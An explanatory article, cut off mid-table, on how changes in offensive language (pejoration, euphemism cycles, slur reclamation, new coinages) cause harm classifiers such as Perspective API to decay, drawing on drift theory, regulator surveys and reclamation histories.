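# How changes in offensive language make harm classifiers go out of date

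## What harm classifiers learn and the ways offensive words change

A harm classifier is a computer model that labels text as toxic, hateful or in breach of a platform's rules. Social networks and newspapers receive more posts than their staff can read, so they use harm classifiers to hide some posts, warn the people writing them, or pick out the ones a human moderator should read first. Developers train a classifier on examples that people have already labelled, but the ways people insult each other keep changing afterwards. People coin new words, give harmless words an offensive sense, and reclaim old slurs as terms of pride. Linguists call a change over time in what a word means or conveys *semantic change*. It can make a classifier less accurate, but so can a new topic in the news, a wave of abuse or a change to the platform's rules, and the effects are easy to confuse.

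### From labelled posts to a decision

Perspective API is a convenient example because many people have used and studied it. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered it free since 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Harm classifiers learn from labeled comments. Raters read comments and mark the toxic ones, meaning those so rude or unreasonable that they are likely to drive someone out of a discussion. In one Jigsaw data set, 3 to 10 raters judged each comment, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic*. Labels can also come from moderators' decisions. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) uses 256,173 comments sent to a large German newspaper and labels as abusive the 16,850 that moderators rejected.

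Software then turns each text into numbers and trains the model by adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Justen and colleagues used a simple version, in which the numbers record how often a comment contains each of 3,000 common words and word pairs, and how distinctive each one is. Neural networks also use word order and context. Both kinds of model learn associations between patterns of words and labels. Google's *When computers learn to swear* accordingly describes Perspective's score as a measure of how similar a comment is to those that people had called toxic.

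The associations can be wrong in ways nobody intended, because training does not separate a word's meaning from the kinds of comments it appears in. Early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* attributes this to the training set, where most comments containing such terms were toxic.

The trained model gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold that triggers an action. In the commenting software that Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* documents, the default threshold is 0.8. A writer whose comment scores higher gets a warning and a chance to revise, and a revised comment that still scores too high goes to a moderator. The scores come from Perspective, which Jigsaw scaled against a set in which half the comments were toxic, according to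 *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). No real comment section has that proportion, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of a violation. Perspective also scores the text alone, without information about who wrote it or to whom.

### Counting the errors

A classifier can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. The counts in this table are invented, for a day with 100,000 posts.

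| | Violations | Harmless posts | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 98,700 | 99,000 |
| Total | 700 | 99,300 | 100,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all posts that are violations, here 0.7%. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that are violations, here 400 of 1,000, or 40%. *Recall* is the share of violations that the classifier flags, here 400 of 700, or 57%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 47%. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the classifier gets right, is 99.1% but nearly useless, since a program that flagged nothing would score 99.3%. *Macro F1*, which many researchers report, averages the F1 for violations with the F1 for harmless posts. Here it is 73%, and most of that comes from the harmless posts, which are easier to classify.

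These numbers are about as good as the public tools managed on real traffic. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022 and had three people label each one. Hate speech made up 0.7% of posts on average and less than 2% in every language and country they sampled. The best F1, which combines precision and recall, was 47%, on tweets from India. Average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds, was 9.4% on the random tweets, against 40% on the data sets that academics usually test on. They attribute the gap partly to classifiers confusing merely offensive posts with hateful ones, and partly to academic data sets emphasising different target groups from those people actually attack. Neither cause has much to do with the classifier's age, so poor performance on live posts doesn't show that a classifier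 has gone out of date.

Precision and F1 also depend on how common violations are. If the classifier in the table kept flagging 57% of violations and 0.6% of harmless posts, but violations fell by half to 350 a day, its precision would drop from 40% to about 25% and its F1 from 47% to about 35%. This would happen even though no word had changed its meaning and the classifier treated every post as before. On a test set in which half the posts are violations, the same classifier would have 99% precision. Researchers, including Justen and colleagues, often build such balanced sets, and their figures need to be corrected before they can be applied to a live service.

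### Three ways the data can move

*Drift* is any change over time in the text a classifier receives or in the correct labels for that text. Write x for a text and y for its correct label. At a given time, p(x, y) is the probability that a post has text x and label y. Drift has occurred between times t₀ and t₁ if, for some text x,

p_t₀(x, y) ≠ p_t₁(x, y).

Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define drift this way, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) keeps the definition. The joint probability splits into two factors:

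p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x).

The first factor, p(x), describes which texts arrive and how often. It changed abruptly in early 2020, when newspaper readers began writing about quarantine and social distancing. A change in p(x) that leaves every text's correct label the same is called *virtual drift* or covariate shift. What the classifier learned is still correct, but it may have had few training examples like the texts it now receives.

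The second factor, p(y | x), is the probability that a given text is a violation. A change here is called *real concept drift*, or concept shift, and it means that the same text should now be classified differently. Justen and colleagues give the examples of a new hate speech law and a manager who raises the threshold for restricting comments. Changes in what words mean can have the same effect even when the rules stay the same. The decision boundary is the line between texts the classifier flags and texts it passes, and Gama and colleagues stress that only real drift makes the old boundary obsolete. More training data from the old period would not help, because it would reinforce the old classifications.

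Prevalence, written p(y), is worth tracking separately, since the worked example shows how much it can do alone. The literature has no settled place for it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, mention a scheme that calls a change in p(y) *prior probability shift* and gives it a category of its own, whereas Justen and colleagues count it as virtual drift. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift: an Overview*, declines to separate real from virtual drift in the first place, on the ground that the quantities depend on one another. Bayes' rule shows how:

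p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) ÷ p(x).

A short reply such as "go home" can be kind between friends or abusive when a harasser sends it to a stranger. If harassment becomes more common, any one "go home" is more likely to be abusive, even though the phrase's meaning has not changed. So a shift in how often people label a text as abusive does not prove semantic change, because more abusers may simply be using the phrase.

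Outsiders can also mistake a change in the classifier itself for drift. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a changelog. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which other researchers ran the same prompts through a later version, which classified 49% fewer of them as toxic than the earlier one had.

### Six kinds of change in offensive words

*Pejoration* is a word's shift towards a more negative or offensive meaning. Old English *cnafa* meant "boy", then a boy servant, then a sly fellow, and finally became *knave*, a rogue. *It Befalls Words to Fall Down* (Borkowska and Kleparski, 2007) traces that history and the opposite shift, *amelioration*, which turned *knight* from a word for a boy into a title of rank. More recently, "sick" gained the slang sense "excellent" in the early 1980s. Both kinds of shift change p(y | x), so a classifier trained before them will miss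 insults that use words that have become offensive and flag compliments that use words that have become positive.

The *euphemism cycle*, or euphemism treadmill, is repeated pejoration. A polite term takes on the stigma of the thing it names, people replace it, and the replacement gradually takes on the same stigma. Careful writers replaced "crippled" with "handicapped" and later replaced "handicapped" with "disabled". Each replacement changes p(x), because the new term was rare or absent in the training data, and p(y | x), as the discarded term becomes an insult. An old classifier will tend to miss insults that use either term.

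*Reclamation* is the use of a slur by its targets in a neutral, friendly or proud sense, as with "queer". Classifiers usually err by flagging these uses as harmful, and Hartmann and colleagues list reclaimed slurs among the language that Perspective flags too often. Reclamation changes the mix of people who use a word, which is particularly difficult for a classifier that receives only text, because an outsider may still use the same sentence as abuse.

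*New coinages* are the simplest case. "Covidiot", a blend that appeared in 2020, was not in any earlier training data. Its arrival changes p(x), and an older classifier will probably miss it, although a model that breaks words into pieces may recognise "idiot". In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) distinguish wholly new words and phrases, such as "long covid", from words built from existing ones, such as "doomscrolling". They took 341 sentences and replaced an ordinary word in each with a recent coinage that had the same meaning, so the classification should have stayed the same. Six of the 20 language models they tested changed their classification on more than 10% of the pairs, and words built from existing ones caused the most changes.

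A word can also gain an offensive sense while keeping its harmless one, which is called *polysemy retention*. "Gammon" still means ham, but since about 2018 it has also been a British insult for white supporters of Brexit. "Snowflake" still means a flake of snow, but it is also used to mock someone as too sensitive. McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection*, compiled 21 such words and checked how they were used in samples of tweets. They found no offensive use of "beta" in the 2019 sample, where it mostly referred to unfinished software. In the 2020 sample, eight of 56 uses were insults for a man seen as weak. A classifier judging by the word alone would still make the fewest errors by labeling every use harmless, but it would miss all eight insults.

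| Kind of change | Example | What moves | Likely error of an older classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pejoration | "knave", from boy to rogue | p(y \| x) | Misses |
| Amelioration | "sick" as praise | p(y \| x) | False alarms |
| Euphemism cycle | "handicapped" gives way to "disabled" | p(x) for the new term, p(y \| x) for the old | Misses |
| Reclamation | "queer" as a proud self-description | p(y \| x), depending on the speaker | False alarms |
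| New coinage | "covidiot" | p(x) | Misses |
| Polysemy retention | "gammon", "snowflake" | p(y \| x), in some contexts only | Misses; false alarms if retraining overcorrects |

The middle column is a simplification. A new insult is unfamiliar text, and an old word with a new sense is familiar text whose correct label has changed, but this distinction holds best for single words. In whole sentences the two can overlap, because people write new sentences when they use a word in a new sense. "Typical gammon, shouting at the radio" would have been an odd thing to write in 2005. Lu and colleagues note that the two sources of drift often occur together.

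Not every error of these types comes from changes in language. McGillivray and colleagues used tweets from late 2018 and 2019 to train a classifier that relied on word lists, tested it on tweets from 2020, and sorted its mistakes by hand. Two readers agreed on the cause of 178 mistakes. Of these, 96 were false alarms over offence-related words in harmless use. Another 20 were misses in which the offensive word was not on the list, and only some of those words had recently changed their meaning. Many of the mistakes would have occurred even if the classifier had been tested on the day it was trained.

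An operator needs to isolate *decay*, the accuracy a classifier loses as the gap grows between its training data and the text it classifies. Once decay passes the level the operator accepts, the classifier is *stale* and needs a *refresh*, which may mean new training data, weights or word lists, a new threshold, or a revised written policy. Researchers can estimate decay in advance with a *time-ordered split*, a test in which all the training text is older than all the test text. Decay is harder to detect once the classifier is in use. A *label-free monitor*, a statistic computed from incoming text or model scores without human labels, may pick up a burst of unknown words. It can easily miss "gammon", because the word itself was not new, and Gama and colleagues note more generally that real drift need not show in the incoming data. Detecting such drift requires an *audit sample*, a set of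 recent posts that people have labelled to measure the deployed classifier's performance. At a prevalence of 0.7%, a random sample of a thousand posts will contain only about seven violations.

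## How fast words become offensive and polite replacements wear out

Historical linguists can describe the direction in which offensive words have changed more confidently than the speed. Most well-documented changes were slow. Borkowska and Kleparski trace the history of "wench", which meant a child of either sex in Old English, a girl by the end of the 13th century and a female servant by the end of the 14th. In the 16th century it came to mean a young woman of rustic or working-class origin. Each step took a century or two. Changes at that speed would barely affect a classifier retrained even once a decade.

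How fast a word becomes offensive depends heavily on what it names. Borkowska and Kleparski report that words for women get worse far more often than they get better, while words for men get better far more often than they get worse. "Page", for instance, rose from a word for a boy to the title of an attendant at court. The pattern fits a definition of pejoration they quote from the linguist Stevick, in which a word worsens when its users' attitude to the thing it names turns from favourable to unfavourable. When people already look down on the thing, a new polite name for it can become offensive within a few decades. Most of the fastest changes described in the linguistic literature are of this kind.

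### Why polite words wear out

Sharon Henderson Taylor named the "euphemism cycle" in a 1974 article on terms for low intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker popularized the idea as the "euphemism treadmill" in a 1994 *New York Times* article. Pinker argued that "concepts, not words, are in charge" (quoted in Wiktionary's entry *euphemism treadmill*), so a new name doesn't improve the standing of the thing it names. He added that names for minorities would stop changing once their members had achieved equality and respect.

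The observation itself is older. The Danish linguist Otto Jespersen described it in 1905 as the usual destiny of euphemisms, according to Burridge, in *Euphemism and Language Change*. Burridge and Keith Allan turned it into a law of semantic change, "bad connotations drive out good", after the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Speakers want to mention something embarrassing or stigmatised, and choose a word that has no bad associations.
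2. They use it for the stigmatised thing again and again, and the bad associations come to dominate. Burridge cites experiments from 1957 in which Charles Osgood and colleagues had people rate words on seven-point scales such as good to bad. The unfavourable part of an expression tended to colour the rest.
3. The next generation learns the word as the ordinary name for the thing and has no sense that it was ever polite.
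4. Speakers who want to be polite look for another word.

If the third step needs a new generation, one cycle should take about 20 to 30 years, although Burridge doesn't give this figure.

*Changes In expressive meaning*, a 2025 conference abstract by the linguist Gerhard Schaden, describes an attempt to reproduce the cycle in a computer simulation. The model represents a society's attitudes to something, such as a minority, as a distribution between −1 (very hostile) and 1 (very favourable). The distribution can have several peaks, such as hostile, indifferent and favourable groups, and each group can have its own preferred words, so a speaker's choice of word signals an attitude. Social pressure pushes everyone to signal the most favourable attitude they can credibly claim, which can't be too far from their real one. Listeners get used to these signals and discount them. They can then infer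 little about a speaker from a word that once marked a warm attitude, the formerly neutral word begins to sound cold, and the openly hostile word may disappear. Eventually the most favourable group introduces a new word and the process starts again.

Schaden found that the cycle appears whether attitudes stay fixed or gradually move towards the polite signals. This is hard to reconcile with Pinker's remark about minorities. In the simulation, names keep changing even while attitudes improve, because the most sympathetic speakers still want to stand out from the rest. Frequent name changes would then be poor evidence that prejudice had stayed the same. However, the abstract does not relate the simulation's rounds to years, so it gives no measure of how fast names change.

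### Polite words that last

Many euphemisms never wear out. According to Burridge, English speakers have used "sleep with" for sex since the 10th century and "pass away" for dying since the 14th. "Elderly" dates from the early 1600s and is still respectful, though only barely. Other euphemisms disappear before they acquire bad associations. Few people now say "golden ager", for example. Burridge's explanation is that a playful or showy expression stops attracting attention once people have heard it often enough, so speakers replace it with a fresher one.

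McGlone, Beck and Pfiester argued in 2006 that familiarity helps a euphemism stay polite. In their survey, people rated common expressions such as "pass away" as more polite than rarer ones such as "jump the last hurdle". They suggested that people hear a familiar phrase without thinking about what it avoids. They attributed the replacement of euphemisms to changes in the things being named, as when the water closet developed into the modern bathroom.

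Burridge has good replies to both points. Technology often changes without forcing people to rename things. We still write with a "pen", which comes from a word for "feather", and cars still have dashboards, which once kept mud off coach drivers. Familiarity can't fully explain why some expressions last either, because an expression has to survive for some time before it becomes familiar. Burridge notes that durable expressions tend to be vague, but concedes that why some of them last so long remains a mystery.

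In these examples, most of the durable euphemisms describe events, such as dying or having sex, whereas the ones that fail quickly tend to label people. A label for a kind of person is easier to turn into an insult than a phrase like "pass away". Words for smells, which also don't label people, have changed slowly. "Stench" and "stink" are more than a thousand years old and the most unpleasant, "odour" arrived in the early 1300s and has only begun to sound unpleasant, and "aroma", from the 1800s, is still pleasant. If the pattern holds, it is a problem for harm classifiers, because labels for people are the words they most need to get right. However, "elderly" is a label for people that has lasted, and nobody has tested the idea on a list of words drawn up beforehand.

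### Dated cases and why they exaggerate the speed

The table gives six cases in which public markers date both the start and the end of a term's accepted use. The dates for "geriatric" come from Burridge, and the adoption date for "mentally retarded" comes from Stollznow's *Ableist Language and the Euphemism Treadmill* (2020). The other markers are laws and, in one case, the name of a charity.

| Term | Accepted as neutral | Dropped or marked as offensive | Interval | A later term |
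|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Idiot", "imbecile" | 1913, as categories in the Mental Deficiency Act in Britain | 1959, when the Mental Health Act abandoned them | 46 years | "subnormal" |
| "Mentally retarded" | Mid-20th century, as a diagnosis | 2010, when Rosa's Law removed "mental retardation" from US health, education and labour law | About 60 years | "intellectual disability" |
| "Handicapped" | 1975, in the title of a US education act | 1990, when Congress renamed the act | 15 years | "with disabilities" |
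| "Spastic" | 1952, in the name of Britain's Spastics Society | 1994, when the charity became Scope | 42 years | "with cerebral palsy" |
| "Geriatric" | 1920s | By the 1960s, contemptuous in everyday use | About 40 years | "older" |
| "Negro" | Late 1970s, in two US statutes | 2016, when Congress replaced it | Just under 40 years | "African American" |

The intervals look fairly consistent, but their length depends on which events are used to mark the start and end. Laws are slow both to adopt terms and to drop them. Stollznow writes that "mentally handicapped" had developed negative connotations in the 1960s, a decade before Congress put "handicapped" in the title of an act. According to Stollznow, "retarded" became an insult almost immediately after doctors adopted it, yet it stayed in US law until 2010. The statutes in the table used "Negro" well after it had lost ground to "black". Depending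 on the events chosen, the interval for the same word can be a few years or half a century. The earlier date is the relevant one for a classifier, which has to recognise an insult as soon as people start using it as one.

A word can also become offensive in one use and stay acceptable in another. "Handicapped" is mostly derogatory when it refers to a person, but Stollznow notes that many people still accept it for a parking space. Educators introduced "special" as a kinder word, but people soon criticised it as patronising. It remains in established names such as the Special Olympics.

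The larger problem is that these are textbook cases because the words changed. A euphemism that stayed polite, such as "pass away", would never have made it into the table. The cases can therefore show how long the change took for words that became offensive, but not how quickly words in general become offensive. Estimating that rate requires counting all the words that could have changed over the same period, including those that didn't.

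Large collections of text could supply one. Kapron-King and Xu (2021), in *A diachronic evaluation of gender asymmetry in euphemism*, assembled 106 pairs of a euphemism and the blunter term it replaces, and followed them through Reddit posts, the *New York Times* and the records of the US Congress and Canadian Parliament, between 1951 and 2020. For each pair they calculated

p = uses of the euphemism ÷ (uses of the euphemism + uses of the blunter term).

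A rising p would show a replacement taking over, and the years it took to go from, say, 10% to 90% would measure how fast that happened. Kapron-King and Xu tested whether women use euphemisms proportionately more than men (they don't) and did not estimate speeds. Their list also has the selection problem, because some of the pairs come from articles about people's changing preferences. Several expressions appear twice, as the polite term in one pair and the blunt term in another. For example, "illegal immigrant" is the milder alternative to "illegal alien" and the harsher alternative to "undocumented immigrant". Rarity is another obstacle, since only 32 of the 106 pairs appeared often enough in their Reddit samples to analyse.

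### Surveys that repeat the same words

The best evidence based on a known number of people comes from New Zealand, where the broadcasting regulator, the Broadcasting Standards Authority, has surveyed the public about offensive words since 1999. For its latest report, *Language that may offend in broadcasting (2025)*, researchers asked 1,501 adults about 31 words in September 2025. For each word they knew, respondents said whether it was totally unacceptable in all 12 broadcast settings, acceptable in all of them, or acceptable depending on the setting. The report gives figures going back to 2013 for 13 of the words. For six of those, this table shows the percentage of respondents who found the word totally unacceptable in every setting.

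| Word | 2013 | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 | Net change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| An anti-gay slur | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 | +13 |
| "Retard" | 39 | 43 | 45 | 51 | +12 |
| "Bitch" | 20 | 25 | 29 | 32 | +12 |
| "Arsehole" | 26 | 29 | 32 | 31 | +5 |
| "Fuck" | 43 | 39 | 37 | 38 | −5 |
| A blasphemous expletive | 64 | 55 | 46 | 53 | −11 |

Over the 12 years, eight of the 13 words became less acceptable and five became more acceptable. The median change was 8 points in either direction, and no word moved by more than 13. Most insults aimed at a group became less acceptable. The anti-gay slur, the strongest racial slur, "retard", "slut" and "bitch" each moved 8 to 13 points in that direction. Blasphemy and the variants of "fuck" became more acceptable.

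Only two of the 13 words (about 15%), "retard" and the anti-gay slur, went from under half of respondents to over half during the 12 years. With so few words, a true figure anywhere from 2% to 45% would be compatible with this result, even if the 13 had been a random sample.

Between 2021 and 2025, 15 of the 26 words that appeared in both surveys became significantly less acceptable and ten showed no significant change. One, "mental", became more acceptable, with the share of people rejecting it everywhere falling from 26% to 20%. For the average word, that share rose by about 4 points. The rise included ordinary swearing as well as slurs, so much of it may reflect a stricter public mood rather than changing views of individual words. The share for "retard" rose by 6 points, only 2 more than average. The regulator suggests that debates in and around Parliament explain the sharpest rises,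 of 9 points each, for two words that demean women.

In earlier years, many words became more acceptable. The Broadcasting Standards Authority's *What Not to Swear* (2010) reports that 12 of 23 words became significantly more acceptable between 1999 and 2005, and 14 of 23 between 2005 and 2009. The second figure is less trustworthy because the survey method changed. *What Not to Swear* (2013) explains that interviewers questioned people face to face in 1999 and 2005, and that later surveys were online. People may well admit to more tolerance of swearing online than to an interviewer. Between 2009 and 2013, when the method stayed the same, the Broadcasting Standards Authority found little change. Even as words became more acceptable between 1999 and 2009, their order from most to least offensive stayed largely the same.

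These surveys have a denominator, but it consists of words the regulator expects to offend people. The regulator replaced eight of the 31 words for the 2021 survey, according to RNZ (2022), and five more for 2025. The results can show how fast known offensive words become more or less acceptable, but not how often a harmless word such as "gammon" becomes an insult, because nobody surveys the public about thousands of harmless words in case one becomes offensive. Respondents were also judging what is fit for broadcast, and a word can become less acceptable on the radio without changing its meaning.

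British surveys show attitudes changing in the same direction but give less evidence of how much. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, asked 368 people about 186 words in February 2021. Its report, *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and Radio* (2021), describes increasingly relaxed attitudes to swearing and growing concern about discriminatory language, especially about race. Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), based on a much larger survey of 4,289 adults, calls its findings broadly consistent with those of 2021. Participants again thought that society had become more tolerant of swearing and less tolerant of discriminatory language. At least 1,000 people assessed each of 183 terms in the new survey. The results are a good baseline for the next survey, but because Ofcom had not given individual terms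 their own ratings before, they are a poor basis for counting how many words have become more or less offensive since 2021.

### Slang and the widening of harm

Slang turns over much faster. Burridge cites a study of student slang at the University of North Carolina in which fewer than 10% of the expressions survived for 15 years. If the rate of loss was constant, at least 14% of the remaining expressions disappeared each year, and half of the original list was gone within about four and a half years. The study covered student slang of every kind, so few of the expressions may have been insults. Some slang lasts for centuries. "Screw" and "shag" were already in a dictionary of vulgar English from the late 18th century, though most of the other slang in it has long since fallen out of use.

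Online, words can come and go within a few years. Stewart and Eisenstein (2018), in *Making "Fetch" Happen*, followed nonstandard words through three years of Reddit comments and saw some of them rise and then decline. Words that people used in more varied phrases lasted longer. A new sense can spread just as quickly. Within a year, the insulting sense of "beta" turned up in the tweets McGillivray and colleagues studied, although they had picked the word because they suspected its meaning was changing. Regulators are slower to catch up. By 2021 Ofcom was asking focus groups about a radio clip from July 2018 in which the presenter explained "gammon" as an insult.

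Counting which words survive misses some of this turnover, because a single word can also gain and lose senses. *The SlangTrack Dataset* (Aloraini, Nenadic and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which "salty" describes a soup, a resentful loser, a worn jacket or a tough veteran. If one of these senses replaced another, a word list would not change.

The words people use to define harm also change in meaning. *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology* (Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam, 2019) compared how psychologists used words such as "harassment", "bullying" and "trauma" in journal abstracts over about four decades. Several had broadened. "Bullying" spread to the workplace, and "harassment" and "trauma" took on more psychological meanings. These words are not insults, but they appear in platforms' rules and raters' instructions. If raters in 2026 understand "harassment"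 more broadly than raters did in 2006, they may label the same post differently even though the words in the post have kept their meanings. Psychologists' usage is only indirect evidence of how raters understand these words, so the size of this effect on labels is unknown.

### Words that come back

Some shunned words return to ordinary use. "Bugger" caused national outrage in New Zealand in 1999, when it appeared in a pickup truck advertisement, but it is no longer among the most offensive words, according to the Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Public views on offensive language harden, racial slurs least accepted*. Religious exclamations also lost force in Britain. Church Times' *Blasphemy 'OK' before watershed, Ofcom research says* (2016) reported that the public by then regarded "Jesus Christ" and "goddam" as only mildly offensive. Reclaimed words can also return to use, but their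 acceptability depends much more on who is speaking.

A word that has become more acceptable can become less acceptable again. The share of New Zealanders who found the blasphemous expletive unacceptable in every setting fell from 64% in 2013 to 46% in 2021, then rose to 53% in 2025. A rule that extrapolated the decline from 2013 to 2021 would have wrongly predicted a further fall by 2025.

"Retarded" is the most conspicuous recent case. In the United States, the podcaster Joe Rogan celebrated the word's return in April 2025, and in November President Trump used it to describe the governor of Minnesota. Prominent people can use a word more freely without the public minding it less. In New Zealand, at least, disapproval of "retard" was higher in September 2025 than in any earlier survey since 2013. A classifier may therefore have to handle more posts containing the word even as more people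 consider it unacceptable.

### The range of speeds

These rates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and the fastest ones have the weakest evidence. Averaging them into a single rate for offensive language would make no sense, because the New Zealand surveys measure disapproval, the slang study measures survival, and the dictionary histories measure the arrival of new senses.

| Kind of change | Approximate speed | How good the evidence is |
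|---|---|---|
| Pejoration of ordinary words | One or more centuries per step | Good dates for individual words, but no denominator |
| Official names for stigmatised groups and conditions | 15 to 60 years from acceptance to removal; use as an insult can start much sooner | Good dates for removal, but cases chosen because they changed |
| Euphemisms for events such as death and sex | Centuries, for those that last | A handful of survivors |
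| Disapproval of words already known to offend | A median of 8 points in 12 years; 2 of 13 words crossed the halfway mark | The best available, though from one country and a short list |
| Broadening of concepts such as harassment | Decades | Measured in psychologists' writing; effect on raters unknown |
| Disappearance of slang | Half gone within about four and a half years | One campus study, assuming a constant rate |
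| New insulting senses online | About a year in the quickest cases | A few words that researchers already suspected |
| Return of a shunned word | Four years to two decades, sometimes only temporary | Repeated surveys, but few words |

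## How fast slurs are reclaimed and what this does to false alarms

The targets of a slur usually reclaim it among themselves while outsiders go on using it as an insult. During that period, which may never end, the same sentence can be affectionate from one writer and abusive from another. A classifier that sees only the sentence will misclassify some posts containing the slur, no matter how recently its developers trained it.

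### How a group takes over a slur

Philosophers of language disagree about whether reclaiming a slur changes its meaning. In the *echoic account*, which Claudia Bianchi proposed in 2014, the meaning can stay the same. Speakers repeat the bigots' word, often ironically, while making it obvious that they reject the contempt behind it. Jusińska (2021), in *Slur Reclamation*, recounts Bianchi's example of a gay man who uses an anti-gay slur to tell a gay friend that a new colleague must be gay. He means what he says about the colleague, but he is also mocking the idea that gay people deserve contempt. The irony works only if listeners can tell that he rejects the insult, and belonging to the group is strong evidence that he does. A well-meaning outsider who says the same thing may sound like a bigot to anyone who overhears it.

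Robin Jeshion objected in 2020 that an ironic insult leaves the insulting meaning intact, so irony alone can't explain how a slur loses its force. In Jeshion's *polysemy account*, people imitate the new use until the word has a second conventional meaning alongside the old one. Jeshion also distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. In *pride reclamation*, the group offers the word to everyone as an acceptable name, as with "queer" and "Black". In *insular reclamation*, the word expresses camaraderie inside the group and outsiders may not use it, as with the n-word.

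Jusińska combines the two accounts into a sequence. Members of the group first echo the slur mockingly, some come to identify with this use, and others copy them until a new convention takes hold. Most outsiders notice only then. They may adopt the new meaning, leave its use to the group, or make it blander, as when "queer" went from a confrontational word to an umbrella term. The new meaning can replace the old one or coexist with it, and the process can stall at any stage.

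For a classifier, Jeshion's distinction between pride and insular reclamation matters more than the dispute about meaning. An ironic echo of a slur is harmless whether or not the word has gained a new meaning, so the correct label can change before the meaning does. After pride reclamation, the ambiguity between hostile and harmless uses can fade once outsiders also use the word politely. Insular reclamation preserves the ambiguity, because the group's friendly use doesn't make it acceptable for outsiders to use the word that way.

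Reclamation can also succeed in one sense and fail in another. *The successes of reclamation* (Cepollaro and López de Sa, 2023) distinguishes *felicity*, whether a particular use counts as part of a reclamatory practice, from *accomplishment*, whether it achieves aims such as solidarity or weakening discrimination. A moderator judging one post needs to know about felicity, because a friendly use is still friendly even if it does nothing to reduce prejudice.

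The psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues ran ten experiments on part of what it takes to reclaim a slur. In the first, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur*, volunteers named a slur for their own social group. Half then recalled a time when the group had power and half a time when it was powerless, and all of them rated how willing they were to apply the slur to themselves. Those who had thought about power were more willing. *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (Galinsky and colleagues, 2013) summarises further experiments, in which the group's power mattered but the individual's did not. People felt more powerful after labelling themselves with the slur, observers saw them and their group as more powerful, and the slur then seemed less negative. Ordinary labels such as "woman" and "straight" had no such effects.

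These results make it plausible that reclamation reinforces itself, since a group with a little power is more willing to use the slur, and using it makes the group look stronger. They don't show how long public usage takes to change, because the experiments measured only how people rated words and speakers in a study. A slur can hurt a participant less for an hour without its meaning changing for anyone else.

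### Dating three reclamations

"Queer" has the best-documented history. According to LAist, its use as a slur in the United States came to a head in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. Organised reclamation can conveniently be dated to the 1990 Pride parade in New York, where activists handed out a leaflet called "Queers Read This". Jusińska traces the leaflet to members of Queer Nation, a group formed amid the AIDS crisis and a rise in anti-gay crime. Nylon's *Where Does The Word "Queer" Come From?* quotes the leaflet as explaining that activists used the word to remind themselves "how we are perceived by the rest of the world". This is very close to Bianchi's echo, since the word had to still be heard as an insult.

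"Queer" gained wider acceptance in steps. By 2004, television series such as *Queer Eye for the Straight Guy* had made it a fashionable synonym for "gay", which the activists had not intended. In 2013 the Pew Research Center surveyed "gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender" adults. Its 2025 report, *The Experiences of LGBTQ Americans Today*, added queer adults to the list, 35 years after the leaflet.

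Acceptance of "queer" is still incomplete. *A Queer Revolution* (Brontsema, 2004) describes the view that a slur can't be separated from its derogatory meaning and so shouldn't be reclaimed. LAist warns that calling someone "a queer", as a dehumanising noun, is still grossly inappropriate. The Advocate reported that in a nationally representative study by the Williams Institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, only 6% of sexual-minority adults in the United States chose "queer" to describe themselves. This figure doesn't measure opposition, since many of the other 94% may not object to the word but prefer another.

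"Gay" spread faster, at least among organisations. Radical Copyeditor (2021) cites the historian Rictor Norton's count of 50 homosexual or "homophile" organisations in the United States in early 1969. After the Stonewall riots that summer, activists founded the Gay Liberation Front, and another 200 groups had formed by the end of 1970. Within three more years, the total passed a thousand. Jusińska treats "gay" as a completed reclamation in which the new meaning replaced the derogatory one. This slightly overstates the change, since schoolchildren still use the word as an insult.

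The n-word is still an insult after more than a century of friendly use among Black people, which shows how long a reclamation can remain partial. Jusińska, drawing on work by the linguist Jacquelyn Rahman, reports that the word became a racist slur during the 19th century and that enslaved people developed their own use of it, with associations of survival and solidarity. Hip-hop made this use much more widespread in the late 20th century. Outsiders now recognise it but are not supposed to adopt it, and many Black people reject it too.

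In these histories, reclamation took about five years, took several decades or did not finish, but the histories measure different things. A count of organisations shows who adopted a name for themselves, a television title shows that broadcasters thought it acceptable, and a survey's wording shows what researchers considered respectful. Specialists also disagree about when a reclamation is finished. Bianchi considered the process over for "queer" by 2014, whereas Brontsema had found friendly and hostile uses side by side ten years earlier. The starting dates are doubtful too, since people probably used these words among friends long before the words appeared in leaflets.

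The words are also famous because their reclamation at least partly succeeded. Failed attempts leave fewer records, so an operator can't use the histories to estimate how likely a given slur is to be reclaimed, or how soon. The histories also don't show what share of posts containing the word on a particular service use it kindly, which is the number that matters most for false alarms. That share could change within months if a community moved to the service, even if usage elsewhere stayed the same.

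### The errors that text alone cannot prevent

If a classifier can't distinguish reclaimed uses of a slur from insults, it has to flag all of them or none. Flagging them all produces a false alarm for every reclaimed use, while flagging none misses every insult.

| Reclaimed share | False alarms if it flags all | Missed insults if it passes all | Fewest possible errors |
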